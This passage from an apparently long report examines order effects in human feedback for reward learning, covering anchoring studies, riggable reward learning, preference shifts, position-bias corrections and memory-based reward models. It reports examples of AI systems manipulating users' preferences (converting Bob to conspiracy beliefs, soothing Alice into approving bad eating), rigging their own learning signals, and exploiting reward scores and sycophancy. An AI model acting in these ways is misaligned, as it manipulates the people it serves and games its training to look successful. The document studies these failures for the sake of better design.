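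In all these cases the person who chooses also lives with the result, but a rater often judges on behalf of others. If she marks a robot down for borrowing a ladder before asking, her endorsement confirms that she meant the label. But the neighbours who own the ladders should decide whether the robot must always ask first, and they may disagree with her and with each other. Even the mother's choice isn't hers alone, because the toss is supposed to be fair to her children. Andreoni and colleagues found with lottery tickets that most people would in effect toss again.

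The designer shouldn't settle these disputes alone, because she gains from clean data and a simple reward model. She also chooses the tests and the cut-offs, such as how far apart two scores must be before she calls them inconsistent. She can reduce this conflict of interest by committing to both before she sees which labels they would remove.

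## Preferences formed by the order of experiences and questions

The tests for telling a bias from a preference mostly assume that a person had a preference before the tester asked, but sometimes she didn't. Someone who is asked how much money she would need to listen to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds probably has no figure in mind. She will name one anyway, and it may depend on what she heard just before the question.

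Her figure is a constructed preference, because she forms it while answering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes research in which equivalent ways of asking led to systematically different answers. For example, people may favour one option when they choose between two and the other when they put a price on each. Slovic asks in what sense the preferences exist if each procedure gives a different ranking.

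A person's answer can't be biased if she had no view to misreport. If the answer becomes her lasting preference, she will report it accurately in later feedback. A designer then has to decide whether a preference formed this way deserves the same respect as any other.

### An arbitrary number and the prices that followed

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued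 the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

The researchers suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine. If her number is 25 and she happens to say she would pay $25, she has to price a better wine above that to be consistent. Her later prices seem to reflect settled tastes, even though they depend on a first answer that was largely accidental.

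The students might have been unsure what the products were like, so most of the other experiments used an unpleasant sound that people heard before pricing it. In one, 90 students named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to the sound for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some priced the shortest duration first and others the longest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
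|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer sounds. But the first price students asked for depended only weakly on the sound's length, and they adjusted their later prices up or down from it. The group that started with the shortest sound asked for about 50% more in total than the other group.

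Another experiment paired three different sounds with 10, 50 and 90 cents. Before pricing each sound, 44 students said whether they would hear it again for the amount paired with it. By the last sound everyone had seen all three amounts, but the first amount still outweighed the most recent one. Students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. If the students had treated the amounts as information about what the sounds were worth, their order shouldn't have mattered.

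Later research suggests that the effect is real but smaller. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found that arbitrary numbers had a moderate effect on prices, weaker than in the early experiments. The research blog Data Colada defended the original result against a claimed failure to replicate it, pointing out that the effect in the replication was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms.

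It is also unclear how long such preferences last. The sessions with sounds typically took about 25 minutes, so they can't show whether anyone would have named the same price a week later. Simon et al. (2008) studied a different kind of change, in which people's preferences shift as they make a decision. These shifts disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A reward model trained on answers like these could reflect preferences that people no longer have.

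Raters usually compare answers rather than price them, which may offer some protection from arbitrary starting numbers. Those numbers didn't detectably change how annoying students found the sound compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. But in a further experiment, 59 people chose between the sound and a drink made of vinegar and Gatorade. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of the sound then put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose question mentioned three minutes. So an arbitrary starting number can affect how people trade off two unlike things. Raters face such trade-offs when one answer is kinder and the other more accurate, though these experiments didn't test that case.

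### Why reflection may not settle the matter

Letting people reflect and using the preferences they then endorse might not remove order effects, because the order in which they encounter the arguments could also affect their conclusions.

Suppose Maya is deciding whether to let an assistant read her private messages so that it can plan her week. The argument for it is that it would save her hours, and the argument against is that her friends never agreed to it. Either argument would move her 4 points if she heard it first, but once she leans one way, an opposing argument moves her only half as far.

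time first: 4 − 2 = +2, so she agrees

privacy first: −4 + 2 = −2, so she refuses

She has heard both arguments in each case, and she would stand by either decision.

Real people may not weigh arguments like this. The nearest evidence comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They varied the order of scenarios rather than arguments, and found that order affected even the principles philosophers endorsed. A more direct test would give the same arguments to two similar groups in opposite orders. If the groups still disagreed after hearing everything, there would be no single answer to what people think on reflection.

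Endorsement is even weaker evidence when a system has influenced the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries about health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is content and approves of what the assistant did, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

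### When the learner chooses what to ask

A system that learns by asking questions chooses which ones to ask. If the question affects the answer, and the system is later scored on how well it satisfies that answer, it can score higher by asking questions that lead to answers that are easy to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. Achieving the goal earns a reward of 10 if it is banking, which is easy, and 1 if it is medicine, which is hard. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1. A child who maximises reward therefore asks the mother, which teaches the child nothing and only selects the easier goal.

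The paper calls such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the average goal it expects to end up with. If h is a complete history of actions and observations and R is the reward function, this means that

Σ P(h | policy) × E[R | h]

is the same for every policy, where the sum runs over all possible histories. The same must hold from any point partway through.

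A stricter condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right goal depends only on facts about the world. The learner can discover these facts but can't change what they imply about its goal. If w stands for a possible world, the condition is

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The child's learning process can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

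| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
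| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

With separate coin tosses, the parents might disagree. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child would be certain of banking after asking the mother and of medicine after asking the father. If the right goal were a fact about that world, it would have to be both careers, so the child isn't discovering a fact.

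Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its side loses. White's victory and black's victory are each still the goal half the time, so the average goal hasn't changed. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

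A riggable learning process can also lead an agent to avoid asking questions. In a simulation, Armstrong and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Both parents would answer "doctor" if asked, but as long as the agent asked neither, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor. It went straight for the money without asking either parent. The agent's expected score was 4.9 under its own learning process, but −0.1 under the mother's answer, which the researchers treated as the correct standard.

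The proposed remedy is to define the goal as whatever the agent would have been told if it had followed a fixed default plan, such as asking the mother. The agent can then try to work out her answer, but it can't change its goal by asking the father instead.

This stops the learner from steering, but somebody still has to choose the default plan. Suppose a customer with no settled idea of a good holiday would prefer the beach or the mountains depending on which the assistant asked about first. Fixing the first question in advance prevents the assistant from steering the customer toward whichever trip is easier to book, but the resulting preference is just as arbitrary.

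Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, people therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, which is awkward when they haven't yet worked out what they want.

### Rewards that change with the person

The child adopts a goal once, but people's preferences keep changing. Carroll and colleagues model this by giving a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the world and her cognitive state.

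In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, three steps of conspiracy theories earn

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so the system prefers to convert him. The researchers prove a more general result for simple settings with two possible reward functions, where the system can cause a permanent switch from one to the other. If the person's average score could be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, this objective favours the switch once the system plans far enough ahead.

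They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Favours converting him even sooner, since his earlier view never counts |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
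| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Can favour clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
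| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | One objecting version can block everything |

An assistant that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change her. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

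ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, is the most cautious objective. It allows a plan only if every possible version of the person expects it to be at least as good as inaction:

value of the plan to each version ≥ value of inaction to that version

Among the plans that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. The rule would permit influence that every version welcomed, but such agreement may be rare.

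The objectives fail in these two directions because of whose preferences they count. If they count those of a version of the person that the system created, the system can gain by creating versions that are easy to please. The system can hardly help anyone change if every version gets a veto, even when the person would later be glad of the change.

We also can't tell from the mathematics which changes are good. If the example involved piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated practicing until he could play but loved it afterwards, all the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would now want the assistant to push him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. Adding Bob's cognitive state to the system's state doesn't help, because it identifies which version of Bob is giving an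 evaluation but not which version's view should count.

### A limit on how far a system may shift someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so they propose limiting it rather than forbidding it. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. At each time t,

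gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline

The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ.

Suppose a traveller would keep giving price a weight of 0.50 when choosing holidays under the baseline. After three conversations with an assistant, the expected weights are 0.52, 0.55 and 0.59. The gaps from the baseline are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, which total 0.16. If B is 0.20 and δ is 0.10, the assistant stays within both limits.

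The proposal compares averages, which gives it a weakness much like the one in the chess example. If an assistant is equally likely to turn the traveller into an obsessive bargain hunter (0.90) or a reckless spender (0.10), her expected weight stays at 0.50. The measured gap is zero, although either outcome would be a drastic change. Comparing the whole range of outcomes instead of the average would fix this.

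A better measure of distance still wouldn't separate teaching from manipulation, because both can move someone equally far. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. One is that the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which restricts how it may change her as well as how much. Another is that, looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, a limit that Alice's assistant might well satisfy.

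The researchers present this as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, what baseline to use and how large the budgets should be. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Constructed preferences raise another difficulty, because the designer can't measure a shift in someone's preference if they had none to begin with.

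### Does the route discredit the preference?

People don't choose the language they hear first, the food they grow up with or the friend who introduces them to jazz. If a preference were illegitimate because it came from an unchosen sequence of events, hardly any preference would be legitimate. On this view, the sister who likes espresso because she happened to start with milky coffee has a preference as legitimate as anyone else's, and a café should serve her espresso.

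This is a good argument against dismissing preferences just because they depend on order. But its defenders need to say when an answer becomes a preference. The espresso drinker has ordered the same thing for years, whereas someone who made up a price on the spot might name a different one 15 minutes later.

They also need to explain what is wrong with converting Bob, since his new tastes have a history like anyone else's. The best explanation is that the act of converting him is wrong. If someone tricks you into loving opera, your love of opera may be real, and a friend who buys you tickets is right to take it seriously, but the trickster still shouldn't profit from it. This explanation is harder to apply when one AI system both changes Bob's tastes and is rewarded for satisfying them.

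The opposing view is that some ways of forming a preference do discredit it. Its defenders need a test that doesn't depend on whether they like the result. Otherwise, they will call the conspiracy theories "manipulation" and the piano practice "education" merely because they prefer the second result.

A test for deception would rule out a system that changes people's preferences by lying to them, but nobody deceived the students in the pricing experiments. They had heard the sound and could see where the number came from.

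Another test is whether the cause gave the person any reason for her preference, but this isn't enough by itself. A social security number is no reason to value a keyboard, and starting with milky coffee is no reason to like espresso. The sister's history did, however, make her enjoy espresso more than she otherwise would have. The students with high numbers demanded more money to listen to the sound, but they don't seem to have found it more annoying than the other students did. This suggests that an arbitrary cause discredits an answer when nothing else in the person's experience has changed to match it. The distinction is plausible, though it relies on experiments that failed to find a difference in annoyance, which is weaker than evidence that there was none.

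It may also matter who chose the order and why. An assistant that asks about beaches first because beach holidays are easy to book is putting its own interests ahead of the customer's. But she might have formed the same preference if the assistant had chosen the first question by tossing a coin. So we can use this test to judge whether the assistant behaved badly, but not whether her preference counts. Even people who think that no history discredits a preference can accept the test.

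The two sides still disagree about Bob after his conversion, since one would respect what he wants now and the other would give weight to what he wanted before. They disagree less when the first question was arbitrary but innocent. Somebody has to ask the undecided customer something first, and she had no earlier preference between beach and mountains. If she would be happy with either, the assistant can book either, but it has no grounds for telling her that her answer revealed what she really wanted.

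## What each answer means for collecting feedback and training

Designers usually have to train a system before anyone has settled whether an order effect is a bias, so it helps to know the consequences of mistaking a bias for a legitimate preference, and the reverse.

Suppose the travel assistant has a budget that buys 18 points of enjoyment over three days, with at most 10 on any one day. If training rewards it for the peak-end score, its best plan puts 10 points on the last day. That day is then both the peak and the end, so the score is 10 whatever happens on the other two days, and a holiday of 4, 4 and 10 scores the same as one of 0, 0 and 10. If the assistant also gets even a small reward for saving money, it will choose the second holiday. A customer who values the sum of her days then loses 8 of her 18 points. She lost only 3 points from the same mistake when the assistant chose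 between two ready-made plans, because neither plan had been designed to exploit the score. A chatbot with the same kind of reward might write one brilliant paragraph and a warm closing line, and take little care over the rest.

The opposite mistake is to train on a plain sum when order matters to people. A holiday scored 10, 6 and 2 has the same sum as one scored 2, 6 and 10, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either, and a customer who cares about the ending gets a good one only by luck. The damage is worse with promises and turn-taking. A robot that earns the same total whether it asks before or after taking the ladder will learn whichever is quicker.

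Mistaking a bias for a legitimate preference is harder to notice than the reverse. If customers' ratings contain the bias, a system trained on them gets better ratings, and the designer sees an apparent success. Mistaking a legitimate preference for a bias produces complaints. But using those complaints to retrain a reward model that can't represent order won't fix the problem, so somebody has to read them.

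Sometimes the designer doesn't need to decide whether an order effect is a bias or a preference. A holiday with successive ratings of 7, 6 and 5 has the same sum as one with ratings of 5, 6 and 7, but the second has a better peak-end score (7 against 6). Booking the second does no harm if the effect is a bias and helps if it's a preference. The distinction only matters when a better ending makes something else worse.

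In those cases the designer has to weigh the harm of wrongly removing an effect against the harm of wrongly keeping it. A robot that asks permission when nobody minds wastes a few seconds, while one that takes things without asking may lose its owner's trust. If wrongly removing the effect is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, she should keep it whenever there is at least a 20% chance that it is a real preference. That ratio is a value judgement that can't be learned from the labels.

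### Cancelling a position effect

Raters have no reason to care which side of the screen an answer appears on, so correcting for this effect is a technical problem. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each answer equally often on each side. Neither answer then gains an advantage from its position on average, but the difference between them looks smaller.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1, and the favoured slot adds 0.5 to whichever answer is in it. Raters choose A with probability σ(1.5) when it is in the favoured slot and σ(0.5) when it isn't. The table shows what a designer would infer from the average of the two rates.

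| True difference | Slot advantage | A chosen in favoured slot | A chosen in other slot | Average | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 2.89 |

The better answer still wins more than half the time in every row, so counterbalancing doesn't reverse any ranking. If all the differences shrink by about the same proportion, the effect on the finished system is like a slightly stronger penalty for moving away from its starting point. Uneven shrinkage is more of a concern. If raters rely on position mainly for answers that are hard to read, such as legal ones, the reward model will understate how much legal answers differ in quality, and the last stage of training will improve them less.

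A designer can avoid the shrinkage by adding a position term, β, to the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(second answer chosen) = σ(G(second) − G(first) + β)

The training program fits the position term β together with the rewards, and the designer sets β to zero when the reward model scores answers for training. The rater from the start of this report chose A 90% of the time when it was on the left and 60% of the time when it was on the right. Averaging her choices gives a reward difference of about 1.1 between the answers. With the position term, the difference is 1.3 and the left side is worth 0.9, which reproduces both of her rates exactly.

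The 5.1-point gap in Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference labels gives a β of about 0.13 if the designer drops the ties, or about 0.10 if she counts each tie as half a win for each slot. Both estimates assume that the two answers in every pair are equally good. If the second answer were better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half, β would have to be about 0.31, rather than 0.13, to produce the same gap with ties dropped, because a small order effect rarely changes the choice when one answer is clearly better. Fitting β along with the rewards is therefore better than estimating it from the overall gap.

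The fit is informative only if the slots were assigned at random. If one language model always wrote the second answer, raising β by 0.3 and lowering all that model's rewards by 0.3 would leave every prediction unchanged, so we couldn't tell from the data whether raters liked the slot or the model.

Using one β for all raters can also hide opposite habits. If half the raters lean left by 1 and the other half lean right by 1, the shared β is estimated as zero, but a true difference of 1 between two answers is estimated as 0.80. Fitting a separate term for each rater would reveal both habits, but only if the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

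Similar terms can represent a tweet's place in the batch or the order of the questions, but the meaning of zero is less obvious there. For the side of the screen, zero is the midpoint between two positions, and nobody cares about the difference between them. For a batch of 50 tweets, the designer could predict the label a rater would give a tweet if she saw it first, when she is fresh, or fiftieth, when she has learned how bad tweets get. The formula works equally well for both, so the designer has to decide which judgment to trust more.

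### Asking raters differently

A designer can try to change how people produce labels instead of correcting the labels afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a delivery game in which raters first learned what each event was worth. They aimed to make people choose by a rule that the designer had picked in advance, either partial return (a clip's total reward) or regret (how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible).

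The researchers tried three methods. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, taught raters to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. In the wording test, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judging by partial return, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judging by regret.

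| Method | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) | 39 to 43 |
| Training, then the same game | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) | 10 |
| Training, then a different game | Yes (p < 0.01) | No meaningful shift | 10 |
| Rewording the question | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant | 9 |

Showing raters the figure demonstrates only that people can be influenced, because calculating it requires the true rewards, and a designer who knew those wouldn't need raters. Training raters and rewording the question can be used in practice, but the groups were very small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for a shift.

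Getting raters to follow the rule didn't always produce a better reward model. After training in the same game, the raters who had learned to use partial return followed it closely, but the rewards fitted to their choices led to comparatively poor behaviour. The researchers attributed this to a known weakness of partial return, that even perfect choices may not reveal enough about the rewards. Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make raters consider where the vehicle ended up, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret, which was the target of a different question.

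These methods are most useful for order effects once the designer has good reason to call the effect a bias. Telling raters to judge the whole clip and not only its ending is reasonable if they agree, after watching it again, that the ending was unimportant. But a rater who has learned to add up the parts of a clip may stop objecting when a robot takes the ladder first and asks later. Her labels would then fit a summed reward very well, and the designer would have no sign that her training had removed a legitimate preference from the data.

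Asking more than one question avoids some of this risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that partial return reflects that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a poor decision. A designer could ask one group which clip had the better result and another which robot behaved better. If event order affects only the second group's answers, raters probably object to how the robot acted. The designer can learn this without telling anyone to ignore order.

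### Reward models with a memory

If the designer decides that an order effect is a real preference, the reward model needs access to the relevant past events. If she knows which events matter, she can add a bit or a counter by hand, as in the example of the robot that needs a key before it visits the treasure chest. If she doesn't know, she can train a model to learn what to remember.

Early and colleagues did this in 2022 with an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries numbers forward from one step to the next, in this case just two. The training data gave only the total reward of each trajectory, so the network had to learn both the rewards and what they depended on. In the key task, a model that scored each position separately predicted the totals with an average squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the version of the LSTM that did best across the tasks. When the researchers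 plotted that version's two numbers, the moments with the key formed separate groups from those without it.

They also passed the memory to the agent, which is easy to overlook. Without a record of whether it has the key, an agent can't reliably choose between the cupboard and the chest, even if the reward is perfect. Agents that received the correct rewards but no memory performed poorly.

A program supplied all the labels in these experiments, and the researchers swapped some of them between trajectories to imitate human error. In nearly every test, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the LSTM did as badly as the model without memory had done on perfect labels. This is encouraging, but random swaps are an easier test than real raters' errors, which follow patterns that a model with memory can learn.

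Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, moved on to human comparisons. Their model gives each moment a reward that can depend on everything up to that point, and an importance weight that can depend on the whole clip:

score of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of moments. The difference between two clips' scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry rule as usual. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. The peak-end rule is the special case in which the most intense moment and the last one each have a weight of one half.

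The researchers compared their model with a state-based reward model and an LSTM based on the one by Early and colleagues. They trained agents on each model and measured how well the agents did the intended task. A score of 100 means expert performance in the maze and locomotion tasks, and success on every attempt in the robot arm tasks.

| Tasks | State-based reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
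|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes and slight for the robot arm. The human raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and gave between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. They also used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip in a single jump. An agent with a state-based reward failed to learn this, presumably because the robot's position in mid-air doesn't show how many times it has flipped.

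These results don't show how much the raters' judgements depended on history. The Preference Transformer also did well when a program produced the labels by adding up state-based rewards with equal weights, so some of its advantage must come from something other than history-dependent judgements. Kim and colleagues suggest that information about the past helps the model learn rewards that guide an agent better. Still, when human labels replaced the program's, performance fell much more for the two simpler models than for the Preference Transformer. In the mazes, people noticed which way the robot was heading, which the program's labels didn't reflect.

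*RLAF* (2025) replaces the human rater with an automaton, which is a short list of modes and rules for switching between them. "No key" and "has key" would be two modes, and reaching the cupboard would switch from the first to the second. The automaton compares trajectories, and a reward model learns from its choices. This method suits a designer who already knows which order she wants, since she can write it down and other people can check it. It can't discover an order that people care about but nobody has written down.

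Many researchers still use the simpler assumption. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the sum of state-based rewards as the standard framework for learning from preferences, and uses it. A chatbot's reward model can receive the whole conversation, but it may not learn to use the earlier parts. For example, if few labelled conversations contain a promise, the model has few examples from which to learn what a broken one looks like.

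### Modelling a bias and leaving it out

A position term is the simplest case of a two-part method. The designer includes the bias in the response model so it doesn't distort the fitted rewards, then trains the agent on the rewards alone.

Kim and colleagues' method does something similar without presenting it as the removal of a bias. Their importance weights help predict the raters' choices, but the agent trains only on the rewards. If the model learned the holiday customer's enjoyment of each day as its rewards and the peak-end rule as its weights, it would correctly predict that she will choose the holiday of 2, 4 and 9 over the holiday of 6, 6 and 6. An assistant trained on those rewards would book the second holiday, because it has the higher sum. That would be the right choice only if her weights are a bias rather than a preference.

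In one maze, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. Those moments may well matter more than the others, so removing the weights isn't obviously an improvement. The rewards can also depend on the past, so they could still contain some of a rater's bias after the weights are gone.

Even when everyone agrees that an effect is a bias, correcting it requires an accurate estimate of its size. Suppose people rate a holiday by adding up the value of each day plus b times the value of the last day, where the true value of b is 0.5.

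| Holiday | Sum | Rating with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 6, 6, 4 | 16 | 18 |
| Y: 5, 5, 7 | 17 | 20.5 |

Holiday Y is actually better than X by 1, but its rating is higher by 2.5. A designer who assumes that b is 0.6 subtracts 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the gap and concludes that Y is better by 0.7, which is slightly too low but still ranks the holidays correctly. If she took b from an experiment on some other kind of experience and assumed it was 1, she would subtract 3 and wrongly conclude that X is better by 0.5, because so large a correction would bias the comparison against good endings.

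In this example, the error in the inferred gap is always three times the error in b, but such a steady relationship isn't guaranteed. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that one can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

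Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a tiny change in raters' choices can matter. If raters choose A over B 99.9% of the time, the inferred difference between them is 6.9. If they choose A 99.99% of the time, the difference is 9.2. A bias that changes fewer than one choice in a thousand would therefore change the inferred difference by 2.3. Near an even split, the same bias would barely change it. Designers can limit this effect by capping extreme rewards and, as Christiano and colleagues did, by assuming that some answers are random.

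Ignoring the bias is also risky. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one that assumed every person was roughly rational. Wrongly assuming rationality did far more harm than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further off. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the large one.

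The paper also found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes a person's rewards easier to infer, if the robot has the right model of that behaviour. More choice data won't provide this model, because choices alone can't separate a reward from the process that produces the choices. The designer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as randomised slots to measure a position effect or a task with known rewards to measure a tendency to favour endings.

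The two-part method is sound for position effects, because that evidence is easy to collect, but it is weaker for a preference about endings. A cautious designer could fit the reward model with and without the correction and see where the two versions disagree. In the holiday example, X and Y rank differently when b is 0.6 than when b is 1, so she shouldn't let the assistant choose between X and Y until she has better evidence about b.

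### Order effects that arise in the reward model or the agent

Clean labels don't guarantee a system without order effects. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for language, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark, and found a position bias in all of them. These models score one text at a time, so the bias was toward positions within the text rather than toward a left or right answer. In one test, the researchers moved the correct option between places A and D in a multiple-choice question. In another, they listed the options in a sentence and put the correct one first or last. The results varied by 2% to 28% between positions. An older model strongly favoured the last option, while the newer ones each favoured at least one position over the others.

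The experiments don't show where the bias came from. It may have come from the raters, or from the language models that developers build reward models on, since other researchers have found position biases in those too. In either case, as well as counterbalancing the order in which raters see the options, the designer has to reorder the options in the text given to the finished reward model and check whether its scores change.

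Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, before it calculates a score. The researchers averaged the activations for two sets of texts that differed in the unwanted feature, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that roughly represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every activation h:

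new h = h − (p · h) p

where p has length 1 and p · h measures how far h points in its direction. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). The first number, which carried the feature, is gone and the second is unchanged.

This significantly reduced the differences between positions in three of the five models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test ruled out a drop of 5 points or more, but that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a noticeable loss could still have passed the test.

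Fein and colleagues also report that correcting a bias can go too far. Developers had trained several of the newer models on data chosen to stop them from favouring long answers, and some of those models then gave higher scores to short wrong answers than to long correct ones. Training a reward model to resist good endings could cause the same kind of problem.

The method also failed on sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less willing to agree with users who were right. Order could raise the same difficulty. A direction for "the apology comes last" might overlap with the direction for "the apology comes after the wrong", in which case removing the first would damage the second. Position is a relatively easy target because a preference for option C seems to have little use.

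Order effects can also appear in the agent that learns from the rewards. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) gave a small neural network two ten-step paths to evaluate. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the other 12.81.

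The network learned with eligibility traces, a method that passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps. At intermediate settings, it assigned a higher value to the path with the peak than to the steady one. According to the researchers, a large reward causes a large change to the network's weights, and because the same weights determine the value of many situations, one large change can have more effect than a series of small ones. The effect disappeared when they switched to an adaptive optimiser, which scales down unusually large changes.

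A designer could therefore reject the peak-end rule, train a perfectly additive reward model and still get an agent that overvalues peaks. How often this happens in practice is unknown, because the experiment used one simple environment and a network with 16 hidden units, while developers usually train large networks with adaptive optimisers. Veselý and colleagues also suggest that the human peak-end rule may have a similar cause. Their experiment gives little support for this, since it involved no people and didn't test whether the last reward had special influence. A designer can test a trained agent for overvaluing peaks by offering it a choice between a steady path and one with a peak, and checking whether it takes the one with the higher total reward.

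### What to record

Some of these decisions will turn out to be wrong, and whether anyone can reverse them depends on what the designer has kept. A dataset that contains only the chosen and rejected answers supports just one interpretation. The following records keep others open:

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| The slot of each answer, and how the form assigned it | Fitting a position term, or dropping one |
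| A code for each rater, and each item's place in the session | Finding individual habits and drift within a session |
| Earlier items, the wording of the question and the screen layout | Testing for contrast and question-order effects |
| The full trajectory, including relevant earlier sessions | Adding a memory to the reward model |
| Ties, refusals to compare and labels that a filter removed | Undoing the filter |
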